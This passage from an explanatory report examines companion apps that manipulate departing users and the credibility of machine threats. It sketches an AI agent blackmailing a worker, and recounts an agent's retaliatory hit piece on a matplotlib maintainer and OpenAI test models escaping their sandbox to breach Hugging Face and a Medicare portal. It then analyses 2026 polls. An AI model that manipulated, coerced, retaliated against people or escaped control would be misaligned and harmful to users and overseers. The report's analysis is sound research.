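These experiments measured what people said they would do. Someone who clicks "I do not go out of the agent's way" might step aside quickly if an industrial cleaning machine rolled towards him, and someone who promises to move for a polite robot might finish loading his luggage first. The results are better evidence that people dislike threats from robots than that they would disobey.

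### Companion apps that object to a goodbye

Companion apps put emotional pressure on people who are trying to leave. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two co-authors studied this pressure in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, the source of the coercive farewell described earlier. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of real conversations, between 11.5% and 23% included a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to include one. A company that wants people to stay longer can therefore often detect when they are about to leave.

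The researchers then sent 1,200 farewells to six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user and, after four exchanges, wrote something like "I think I'll log off now." In five of the apps, 37% of the replies were emotionally manipulative, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, gave no such replies in 200 attempts, so the figure for all six was 31%. The most common tactic was to suggest the user was leaving too soon. About 13% of the manipulative replies used the language of physical restraint.

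The researchers ran experiments with more than 3,300 American adults. In one, 1,161 people chatted with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and, when they said goodbye, received one of six replies, including the coercive farewell. In another, 1,137 people read one of the same manipulative replies, or a neutral one, from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

| Reply to the goodbye | Example | Extra seconds | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
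|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "Goodbye and take care" | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Curiosity hook | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going" | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Neediness | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

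All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral one. The paper describes the largest effect as up to 14 times more engagement, though the averages in its table imply nearly 16 times as many messages and about six times as much time. These multiples make the effect sound larger than it was, because people who received a neutral goodbye wrote almost nothing afterwards. The most effective reply kept people in the app for about 80 more seconds and drew three or four more messages.

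People also differed widely in how long they stayed. Among those who received the restraint message, the standard deviation was 125 seconds, twice the average, so many must have left almost at once while a few stayed for several minutes.

In another experiment, 1,160 people chatted for either 5 or 15 minutes before receiving a curiosity hook or a neutral goodbye. The hook was as effective at keeping people in the conversation after 5 minutes as after 15. This tactic therefore does not depend on a relationship, though 15 minutes is too short to show how much a relationship would add to its effect.

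### Why an angry user keeps typing

Some of the reasons people stay in a conversation also make them want to quit the app. Participants in the first experiment rated how angry, curious and guilty they felt when they read the reply, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. Anger and curiosity statistically accounted for part of the extra engagement, but guilt and expected enjoyment did not. Participants gave these ratings after the conversation ended, so some may have become angry because of what happened while they stayed.

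Anger was linked to writing more messages and more words, but not to spending more time. This makes sense if angry people stop to tell the chatbot off and then leave. A user who reads that Jessie has grabbed her arm might type "Are you threatening me?", as one participant did, and close the window. The app would record another message even though the user has decided she doesn't like the app.

The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people sent at least one more message after a manipulative reply. About 75% of these people said again that they were leaving, so much of the measured engagement was people repeating their goodbyes. Around 15% complained or pushed back, and this rose to 33% after the restraint message.

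People responded differently to the curiosity hook. Everyone in the sampled conversations who received it showed curiosity, often by asking what Jessie wanted to say. The hook kept people longest and did not raise their intention to quit. They rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, so they seem to have noticed the tactic without holding it against the app. Most people have probably heard "one more thing" from friends, and being curious is more pleasant than being told someone needs you.

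It was mainly the coercive, needy and pressing replies that made people stay longer yet want to quit. After the restraint message, people's intention to quit was 28 points higher than after a neutral reply, and their intention to criticize the app to others 32 points higher. A reply suggesting that the user was leaving too soon had no detectable effect on either. But the neutral reply in this experiment was a curt "Okay. That's all for now", which may have put people off and made the manipulative replies look better by comparison.

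No participant in these experiments both talked with Jessie and rated their intention to quit. Those who rated it had only read a short exchange. The same person could plausibly stay to complain and then delete the app, but the researchers did not follow anyone to find out. A company that judged its chatbot only by minutes of use would count an angry reply as a success, and might not notice the problem until the user had left.

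### Politeness, pity and guilt

Politeness may have kept people in the conversation more than guilt did. In the 250 conversations, 43% of people responded politely, as did 44% of those whom the chatbot had told they could not leave. One person offered to come back after eight in the evening. Another, whose chatbot kept pleading, told it that it had "been more than enough". These replies fit the theory that people apply the rules of human conversation to machines out of habit. Fear is a less likely explanation, because people could leave with two clicks and without penalty.

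A machine's pleas can also make people hesitate to act against it. In a 2018 experiment by the psychologist Aike Horstmann and colleagues, people took longer to switch off a small robot when it begged them not to, and some left it on. They might have felt sorry for it, or taken its objection as a sign that switching it off would interfere with the experiment.

But appeals to pity don't work reliably. One of the cleaning robot's messages was "I'm just a poor cleaner who has to do its job." At the station, people trusted this plea less and feared it more than the other friendly messages. In the kitchen, they rated it positively overall but found it more acceptable from a member of their household than from a robot. Babel and colleagues suggest that the plea seems out of place from a robot representing a cleaning company, as it might from a human cleaner talking to a stranger.

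Guilt might matter more to someone with a long attachment to a companion. In the Jessie experiment, participants who received the needy message, in which the chatbot claimed to exist solely for them, had known it for only a quarter of an hour. One replied, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". A person who has talked with the same companion every night for a year is less likely to joke about it. When the companion app Replika removed its erotic roleplay feature, users reported reactions similar to grief, so some people do become attached enough for a plea to hurt them.

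### What makes a threat believable

A threat can work only if the target believes the sender will carry it out. This can be hard to establish, because the sender often loses something by carrying out the threat, and by then the target has already refused. A father who threatens to cancel the family holiday unless his son tidies his room would lose his own holiday too, and the son may know it.

*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants at the University of Osaka played a bargaining game against either another person or a GPT-based agent. Player 1 proposes how to divide 100 points, and player 2 can accept or refuse. If player 2 refuses, player 2 makes a counteroffer. If player 1 refuses that, player 1 makes a final offer, and if player 2 refuses it, both get nothing.

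Delay is costly. Each time the game moves on, the value of player 1's points falls to 60% of what it was, and the value of player 2's falls to 40%. Suppose that both players care only about points and each knows this about the other. Which refusals can player 2 credibly threaten? The answer comes from working backwards from the end:

- In the last round, player 1 can offer almost nothing, because player 2 would get nothing by refusing. Player 1 therefore keeps about 100 points, which are worth 36 after two delays (100 × 0.6 × 0.6).
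- In the middle round, player 2 has to offer player 1 at least 60 points, because 60 × 0.6 is also 36. That leaves player 2 with 40 points, worth 16 after one delay (40 × 0.4).
- In the opening round, player 2 will therefore accept anything above 16 points.

If player 1 first offers 10 points, player 2's threat to refuse is credible because she can get 16 by waiting. If the offer is 30, the threat is not credible because she would end up with 14 fewer points by refusing, so a player 1 who understands the game would ignore it.

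Human players are less predictable. In earlier experiments with this type of game, people turned down offers in ways that suggested they cared about fairness as well as points. A person's threat to refuse 30 points may therefore be believable, because she might be angry enough to give them up. This gives her bargaining power that a player who cared only about points would lack.

It isn't obvious whether a machine would have this power. People who assume that it feels no anger may expect it to accept any offer that leaves it better off, and so ignore its threats. But Tomaino found that people also tend to think an AI's position is fixed. A program with a fixed rule to refuse anything below 40 points would carry out its threat every time, so if people knew about the rule, its threat would be more believable than an angry person's.

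Fu and colleagues did not test threats, but they found that people offered more to human opponents than to an AI. Participants may have worried less that the AI would refuse a low offer, or cared less about treating it fairly. The researchers concluded that people's beliefs were probably not the main explanation.

In some sessions, the AI's earnings could affect another participant's payment. People in these sessions were more willing to accept unfair offers from the AI, and the two sides reached agreement sooner. This suggests that a machine's plea such as "If you cancel, the woman who runs this shop will lose a sale" may work better than "If you cancel, I will be sad", because most people think the shopkeeper can suffer a loss. However, they did not make the AI significantly more generous offers, so a human beneficiary does not make people treat a machine like a person in every respect.

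### Which machine threats people have reason to believe

By this standard, the threats in the robot and companion experiments were weak. Jessie could not grab anyone's arm. A household robot can go on strike, but its owner can restart or replace it. The station robot's threat to call security was the most believable, since a machine can easily send an alert and guards already patrol stations.

Participants' ratings of the station robot's power give some indirect evidence that this matters. When the robot used the harsher strategies, each extra point on the five-point power scale went with roughly four times the odds that someone was in a more compliant category. But the rating was partly based on a question about who had got their way, and anyone who had just agreed to step aside would naturally answer that the robot had. In the kitchen, by contrast, people complied less when they saw the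 robot as more powerful, perhaps because owners resist a vacuum cleaner that they think is trying to take charge.

An AI agent with access to someone's files could make a much stronger threat. It might write to an office worker, "Approve my request by six, or I will send these messages to your wife." It could prove that it has the messages by quoting them, and it could send them in a fraction of a second, so the worker would have good reason to believe that it can carry out the threat. The worker would also have little reason to expect it to hesitate, because it has no marriage, job or freedom of its own to lose.

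He also has to believe that the agent will leave him alone if he gives in. All blackmail has this weakness, because the blackmailer can keep a copy of the material and come back. The problem may be worse with an AI agent, which could lose track of its promise or leave copies where other agents can find them. He can also try to find whoever runs the agent and get them to shut it down, an option that victims of human blackmail usually lack. It is an open question whether people in his position would give in, refuse or try to get the agent shut down.

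Simulated blackmail tests can show what AI models will write, but not how people respond to threats, because the targets are fictional. In a well-known example from 2025, AI models threatened to reveal an invented executive's affair.

### An AI agent attacks a software maintainer

A real case from February 2026 comes closer. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the widely used Python charting library matplotlib, rejected code submitted by an AI agent called MJ Rathbun, and the agent published a personal attack on him. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes the attack as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code.

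Shambaugh did not give in. He told his side of the story publicly and explained the rejection. Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions, partly to limit the work for its volunteers. He had also set the task aside for beginners, and had spent longer writing it up than he would have needed to make the change himself. He argued that helping a newcomer through it would be worth the effort, but that an AI agent would gain nothing lasting from it. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth having, so they would not have accepted the code from anyone.

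The attack had more success with bystanders. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen online took the agent's side. Commenters generally did so where someone had linked directly to the agent's blog, and less where they had first read his own account or the full discussion of the code. He did not blame them, because the attack was well written and emotionally compelling, he wrote, and nobody can check every claim they read.

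His explanation fits the finding by Hackenburg and colleagues that readers hardly notice inaccurate claims. But the estimate is an impression rather than a count, and commenters are seldom typical of readers. Sites that linked to the agent's blog may also have attracted readers who already sympathized with it. Even a careful count could include comments not written by people, since an AI agent wrote at least one under Shambaugh's own post.

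People could side with the agent without believing its accusations about Shambaugh's character. One commenter, whose view didn't depend on those accusations, called the agents victims and thought Shambaugh could have avoided the dispute by rejecting the code for its quality instead of its author's identity.

A second set of false statements followed when the news site Ars Technica covered the story with quotations that Shambaugh had never said or written. The site withdrew the article and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations.

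People also disagreed about whom to blame. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software whose agents take their personality from a "soul document" that both the user and the agent can edit. Shambaugh thought a person might have told the agent to write the attack or to retaliate against anyone who crossed it. Or the agent might have written it without being told to, while following general instructions to be helpful, resourceful and opinionated. He thought the difference hardly mattered, because either way one person could now use a hundred agents to harass thousands of people without being traced. A commenter replied that it mattered a great deal, and that a human had very probably intended to punish Shambaugh.

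Nobody had claimed the agent when Shambaugh wrote this. He later published a follow-up, "The Operator Came Forward". The delay matters because the tool account predicts that people will blame the operator for such attacks, and for those days there was no known operator to blame or to ask for a retraction.

By Shambaugh's account, the agent attacked him after he had refused, so he was punished but never had to decide whether to give in to a threat. Publishing the attack also left the agent with much less to threaten him with, since it had already done the damage. But other maintainers who have read about the case now have a reason to believe an agent that threatens to do the same. A tired volunteer might accept its code to avoid the trouble, and would then have little reason to tell anyone.

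## What polls recorded during the AI incidents of 2026

Scott Shambaugh's dispute with an AI agent involved one volunteer and one piece of code. Later in 2026, the public learned that AI agents had broken into a company's servers and a government website, and some of the people building the technology warned that it might kill everyone. In American polls from those months, the share of people who wanted politicians to make AI a priority clearly rose. There is much weaker evidence that the incidents changed opinions of AI itself, because opinion had been getting worse for some time and pollsters repeated few questions at the right times to measure a change.

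### From an escaped test to calls for a slowdown

In mid-July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing whose agent it was. On 21 July, OpenAI said its own models were responsible. *An OpenAI test model escaped and broke into a real company’s servers* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with their normal safety restrictions turned off. The models got out of the sealed test environment through an unknown security flaw, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face in search of the answers to the test. In August, OpenAI published a 37-page report with more details, including how its agents had compromised some of OpenAI's own systems, according to Digi24's *Cele mai avansate modele AI au scăpat de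 sub control*.

People in the AI industry warned of its dangers in September. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, saying that future systems could escape meaningful human control. Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then argued for deliberately pacing the development of the most advanced AI, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called for stronger safeguards. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. President Trump dismissed such warnings as a hoax.

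The second breach became public on 24 September, although it had happened before the first. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the government on 10 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026). It did so by emailing a public mailbox, which Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called unacceptable (ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). The agent had been looking up spending on medicines for an internal test, and the portal it accessed held no personal records. OpenAI apologized on 29 September and promised to set up an Australian task force (AAP's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026)).

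These events came too close together for most polls to separate their effects. An American who told a pollster on 18 September that AI worried her could have been thinking of the Hugging Face breach, Coxon's resignation, Amodei's proposal or her own job, but not of the Medicare breach, which was still secret.

### Why 39% and 57% do not show a collapse

Some headline figures appear to show a dramatic change. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39% of Americans said AI was having a negative impact on society (The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). In an October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 57% thought AI was bad for society (The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

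The September and October polls used different questions, so comparing them does not show whether opinion of AI changed. The share of all respondents who were negative was 18 points higher in October. But half of the September sample was unsure or did not answer, and only 11% called AI's impact positive, while almost everyone in October took a side, with 42% calling AI good for society. Among respondents with an opinion, the negative share fell from 78% in September to 58% in October.

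A single poll can still show what people thought at the time. In the October poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, and 33% a high risk of human extinction. The breaches may have raised the first figure by frightening people, but people might have given the same answer in the spring, since hacking was a familiar danger long before AI agents could do it.

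CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a poll of 2,051 Americans from 16 to 18 September. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use them to harm others. Very few wanted to stop AI development completely, partly because most thought the United States had to compete with China.

People in other rich countries had similar views that week. For Politico, the polling company Public First asked more than 2,000 people each in Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States about AI. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that between 45% and 51% wanted to pause the development of more powerful systems. Depending on the country, between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would wipe out humanity. The figure in the American poll was much lower, at 33%, but it included only people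 who saw a high risk.

### A three-point rise that could be chance

Reuters/Ipsos has asked about AI's impact on society since March 2026. The share who called it negative rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest figure so far. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. The August figure appears to come from a poll of 1,215 people that Ipsos (2026) carried out from 21 to 24 August.

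Each poll has a margin of error of about 3 points. This means that if Ipsos repeated the poll many times, about 95% of the results would fall within 3 points of the true figure. The margin on the difference between two polls is larger, because one might be too low and the other too high. For simple random samples, the calculation is as follows:

- For August, 0.36 × 0.64 ÷ 1,215 = 0.000190.
- For September, 0.39 × 0.61 ÷ 1,277 = 0.000186.
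- The square root of their sum is 0.0194, so the standard error of the difference is 1.94 percentage points.
- Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 3.8 points.

The best estimate is therefore a rise of 3 points, with a plausible range from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 7. If opinion had not changed, two polls of this size would still differ by at least 3 points about one time in eight. The true margin of error is probably closer to 4 points, because pollsters weight their samples to match the population, which adds some error. Rounding adds a little more, since a published rise of 3 points could be anything from 2 to 4.

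Opinion may still have changed. Polls of this size would usually miss a three-point change, which would represent about eight million American adults. Reuters/Ipsos would need about 4,100 people in each poll to have an 80% chance of detecting it. September's figure was the highest since March, but that is only weak evidence of a trend, because one month has to be the highest even if opinion doesn't change.

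Even if the rise between August and September was real, it would not measure the effect of the Hugging Face breach, because the August interviews took place a month after OpenAI's disclosure. Anyone the breach had turned against AI in July was probably already part of the 36%. The rise would be better evidence about the effect of the warnings from Coxon, Amodei and others, which reached a large audience. According to The Straits Times, 69% of people in the September poll said they had been following the companies' calls to slow down.

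### Repeated questions before and after July

Several other pollsters have asked Americans the same questions more than once. Gallup and Bentley University run a yearly survey, and Semafor reported its latest results. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tracks which issues people want politicians to work on. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026) is especially informative because 1,241 of its roughly 1,300 respondents took part in both rounds.

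| Answer | Earlier | Later | Timing relative to 21 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI has a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, September 2026 | Both after |
| AI should be a top-five priority (Navigator Research) | 11%, August 2026 | 21%, October 2026 | Both after |
| AI needs more regulation (Navigator Research) | 60%, December 2025 | 66%, October 2026 | Before and after |
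| AI endangers humankind (Reuters/Ipsos) | About 62%, August 2025 | 62%, October 2026 | Before and after |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup/Bentley) | 31%, 2025 | Nearly 40%, 2026 | Before and unclear |
| AI will have a negative impact on the US (Annenberg) | 41.9%, February–March 2026 | 39.5%, June–July 2026 | Both before |
| Opposes new data centres nearby (Annenberg) | 48.9%, February–March 2026 | 60.6%, June–July 2026 | Both before |

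The Gallup/Bentley figure is the largest shift in overall opinion of AI, and a rise of almost nine points is unlikely to be due to chance. Attitudes had improved over the previous two years. But Semafor does not say when Gallup did the 2026 interviews. Even if they took place in the autumn, a yearly survey can't show whether people changed their minds before or after July.

The result on humankind is the strongest evidence against the view that the incidents transformed opinion. The Hugging Face breach and the September warnings were both about AI escaping human control, so they should have affected this answer more than most. Yet the October figure was about the same as 14 months earlier. In May 2023, 61% of Americans had already told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could threaten civilization, although the wording was different (Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023)).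 Worry could have fallen in early 2026 and recovered after the incidents, but there is no particular reason to think so.

A stable average can also hide different trends among groups. Since 2023, YouGov has asked Americans whether they are concerned that AI will end humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who are concerned rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. The two groups may have started to diverge long before the incidents. But if people increasingly adopt their party's view of the danger, alarming news may worry one side and not the other, especially when a Republican president calls the danger a hoax.

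### AI as a political priority

The clearest change after July was in responses to Navigator's question about priorities, which asks people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on most. The share who included AI rose by 4 points in the eight months from December 2025 to August 2026, and then by 10 points in the next two months. If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, the margin of error on the 10-point rise would be about 3 points, so the rise is very unlikely to be due to chance.

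The timing fits the September warnings better than the July breach, though the effect of the breach may have built up slowly. It also fits the campaign before the 3 November midterm elections, in which data centres were an issue. People who chose AI as a priority might have wanted Congress to prevent human extinction, protect jobs or stop data centres from raising their electricity bills.

People can also change their priorities without changing their opinions. A man who has disliked AI since 2023 may see no use in asking Congress to restrict it while the industry insists that everything is fine. When the companies themselves call for a slowdown, he may decide that Congress should act, even if his opinion of AI hasn't changed. This could explain why the priority figure almost doubled while answers to the other repeated questions changed much less.

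AI was still far from the top of the list. In October, 61% of people chose inflation and the cost of living, 44% jobs and the economy, and 41% healthcare. 21% chose AI, level with crime and taxes. The August Ipsos poll asked for the single most important problem facing the country, and AI was not among the reported answers, though some people who named it may have been counted under "other".

### Jobs and data centres

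The main alternative to the view that the incidents turned people against AI is that people were already turning against it for other reasons. *How America Turned Against AI According to the Poll Data* (Alberto, 2026) collected dozens of American polls in May, two months before OpenAI's disclosure. In Pew Research Center polls, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025. Gallup found that excitement about AI among people aged 14 to 29 had fallen by 14 points in a year, to 22%, while anger had risen by 9 points, to 31%.

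Opinion of data centres changed even faster. In Wisconsin, the share of voters who said the costs of large data centres outweighed the benefits rose from 55% in October 2025 to 70% in February 2026. In Virginia, which has many of them, the share of voters comfortable with having one nearby fell from 69% in 2023 to 35% in April 2026.

Between the two rounds of the Annenberg survey, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose by 11.8 points, with a plausible range from 6.9 to 16.6. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country fell by 2.4 points, which could easily be chance. These results give some reason to doubt Alberto's view that data centres have become the physical form of a more abstract anxiety about AI. If they were mainly a symbol of AI, one would expect the two measures to rise together. Many people may simply object to a large building that uses a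 lot of water and electricity. In a Gallup poll that Alberto cites, about half of the opponents gave excessive use of resources as a reason.

The second Annenberg round ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI's disclosure. A few of the last respondents may have heard about Hugging Face's announcement, but they could not have known that the agent was OpenAI's. The incidents therefore contributed almost nothing to the rise in opposition to data centres.

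In August 2025, 71% of Americans already worried that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, according to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025). In June 2026, 53% feared that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work (Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026)). The lower figure does not mean that the fear had faded, because it is easier to expect mass unemployment than unemployment in one's own household. In the September CBS poll, people who thought AI would take jobs were also more pessimistic about other aspects of AI, but a generally gloomy person might give both answers.

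For overall opinion of AI, I'd expect most of the decline to come from these older concerns.

The survey by Gallup and Bentley and the older polls show that people had other reasons to become more negative about AI, while answers to the question most closely related to the incidents hardly changed. The incidents and warnings probably did more to make AI seem urgent than to worsen opinions of it. Asking about several specific fears before and after an incident would be a better test. If a breach had changed people's minds, fear of hacking and loss of control should have risen faster than fear of unemployment. In October, 44% of Navigator's respondents put safety and security among their top two concerns about AI, compared with 35% for the economy, but without an earlier figure it is unclear whether that order was new.

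### Britain and Australia

In Britain, too, worry about AI increased, but it is again unclear when the increase began. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in September after a week of warnings, but in May King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) had already found that seven in ten people were worried about AI's economic effects. By late September, 69% of British adults wanted more regulation of AI and 6% wanted less, according to an Opinium poll described in LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. Some 37% wanted to pause the development of the most powerful systems until there were stronger safeguards, and another 18% wanted to stop it altogether.

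Australia should offer the best test of how a breach affects opinion, because in the Medicare breach an AI agent broke into a system belonging to the country's own government, and pollsters had recorded what Australians thought beforehand. Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that the share who thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits rose from 52% in 2024 to 64% in 2026. The breach can't have caused any of this large rise, because it was not yet public.

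Other Australian polls from before the breach used different questions. In a text-message survey of 1,413 people in October 2025, Roy Morgan (2025) found that 61% thought AI created more problems than it solved for them personally, and one in four thought it posed a risk of human extinction within two decades. In January 2026, a survey for Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) found that 46% thought the risks outweighed the benefits. That is 18 points below the Lowy figure from the same year, probably in large part because 21% of the campaign's respondents were unsure, while almost everyone in the Lowy poll chose a side.

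No Australian pollster appears to have repeated any of these questions since 24 September, so it is not known whether the breach changed opinion there. It may not have, because Australians have lived through much more harmful breaches. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists several, including one in 2022 that exposed the data of 9.5 million customers of the phone company Optus, and one that exposed the health information of about 12.9 million people. The Medicare breach did little direct damage by comparison. But it may still have changed opinion, because most breaches are blamed on human hackers, while this one came from a well-known company's product, and the company took weeks to tell the government about it.

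### Whether people used AI less

In the Opinium poll, almost one in four British adults said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of the warnings. Among people aged 18 to 34, about a third said so. Most of them said they had cut down rather than stopped.

This is weak evidence that use fell. People are often poor judges of why they changed a habit, and a question that mentions the warnings makes it easy to cite them as a respectable reason. Someone who had lost interest in a chatbot by June might sincerely blame the news in September. Many people were also cutting down before the warnings. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026), published on 10 July, found that 42% of people deliberately limited their use of AI, mostly because of concerns about privacy and security. In October, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reported that half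 of Britons still used AI every week and that their concerns did not seem to be stopping them.

American figures on AI use from before the incidents conflict. Ipsos reported in August that 24% of Americans used AI tools "often", up from 17% the previous autumn. But in the Annenberg survey, the share who used AI almost every day fell from 22% in February and March to 16% in June and July, while the share who had not used it in the past month rose from 16% to 21%. Both changes are slightly larger than chance would usually produce. Students and office workers may use AI less in the summer, which could explain part of the decline. A pollster who found lower use in the autumn could not assume the incidents caused it, because use may already have been falling.

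Frequent users of AI have a better opinion of it. In Britain, 41% of daily users had a favourable view of AI companies and 34% an unfavourable one, while 76% of people who never used AI had an unfavourable view, according to TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*. Using AI may reassure people, but people who dislike AI are also less likely to start using it.

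Many people use AI and worry about it at the same time. Navigator found that 62% of frequent users wanted more regulation, compared with 66% of all respondents. People can use AI and want it regulated, just as drivers can support speed limits. They may also use it because their employer expects them to, or because giving it up would slow them down without making the world any safer.

In the October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 57% of Americans thought AI was bad for society, while 50% thought it was good for them personally. Those figures add up to 107%, so at least 7% of people must have held both views, and the true share could be much higher. For them, a breach at a distant company might strengthen the case for regulation without giving them a reason to stop asking a chatbot for recipes. The petition experiments described earlier also found that opinions and actions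 could change independently.

Better data on AI use may exist for the next incident. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) describes a new monthly survey that will ask American adults the same core questions each time. The first round ran from 9 to 11 October, after both breaches had become public, and Epoch had changed some of the wording since its March and July polls.

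## Whether alarming events change opinion for long

The 2026 incidents are too recent to show whether alarm about AI lasts. Some people who follow the technology think a visible accident would create a lasting demand for control, while others expect the alarm to fade, divide people by party or become routine. Experiments show that a few pages of alarming reading can lower people's opinion of AI within an hour, but they did not measure opinion after that. The best evidence about lasting change comes from nuclear power, where alarm after accidents lasted for years but was not permanent.

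### A Chernobyl for AI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, recalls in Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* that the head of an AI company told him governments would not step in until there was "a Chernobyl-scale disaster". The executive said this was the best case, because otherwise governments might never step in. NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World* attributes much the same view to Russell himself, but the words it quotes are again his account of what a chief executive told him.

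Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* predicts that as the press documents abuses, "the political tides will turn and people will demand action", as has happened with many earlier technologies. OpenAI seemed to hope for a similar reaction when it called its agents' breach of Hugging Face a "warning shot" for the world, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. In this debate, a warning shot is an event that frightens people into acting before something worse happens.

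Some of the people most worried about AI doubt that alarming events will change opinion. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares recall that people used to expect the world to take notice if an AI ever lied to its creators or tried to escape. Models have since done both in tests, and the response was "a collective shrug". They think this is partly because each behavior first appears in its least worrying form, in a contrived experiment and only some of the time, and is no longer news by the time a model does it competently.

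Their main comparison is with COVID-19. Scientists still argue about whether the virus leaked from a laboratory, but Yudkowsky and Soares think even a small chance that it did should have been enough to ban the riskiest research, which deliberately makes viruses more dangerous. No global ban followed, and the subject became more politicized. They do allow that politicians who already wanted to ban superintelligence could use a minor AI disaster as a reason to do it, just as American officials who already wanted to topple Iraq's government used the attacks of 11 September 2001. *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* likewise argues that a disaster works as a warning only for people who already understand what it would mean.

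*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (2026) argues that, to serve as a warning, an event must be sudden, unexpected and visceral, among other conditions. People must also blame AI for it and become hostile to further development as a result. Two cyberattacks that predate capable AI agents show why "visceral" matters. In 2015, hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but the attack made little lasting impression outside the security community. In 2021, an attack on the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, did no physical damage, but it led to shortages and panic buying that many Americans remember. By this standard the breaches of 2026 were weak warnings because, although people could easily blame AI for them, they disrupted almost nobody's daily life.

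Hostility toward AI may be the hardest condition to meet, because an AI disaster can also be a reason to want more AI. After a cyberattack, for example, companies can say that only better models will keep attackers out.

Both sides have something to gain if people believe their predictions. An executive who says that only a disaster will bring regulation makes it sound pointless for his own company to stop first. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt the most advanced AI research now, so they have reason to discourage people from waiting for a disaster. They also set a much higher bar than the executive does, which is a ban on superintelligence. An accident could fall far short of that and still leave people permanently warier of AI, or even lead to stricter rules.

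### Seven pages about catastrophe

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes readers' views of it. They gave Americans seven or eight pages of articles and asked for their views before and after. They excluded people who did badly on a reading test, which left 815. Of these, 718 read neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems, in either human-like or plain wording. One human-like article said that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", where the plain version referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

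The other 97 people read articles about catastrophe, including Anthropic's account of the simulated blackmail tests mentioned earlier and a report on the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn about the technology.

| View (five-point scale) | Before catastrophe articles | After | Change | Average change after neutral articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is good for society | 2.25 | 1.85 | −0.40 | +0.10 |
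| Testing can make AI safe | 2.17 | 1.85 | −0.32 | +0.18 |
| Humans may lose control of AI | 3.21 | 3.07 | −0.14 | −0.55 |

The first row is the most reliable because the question was identical both times. A fall of 0.40 is a tenth of the scale, about as much as the average conversation moved people in the British persuasion study.

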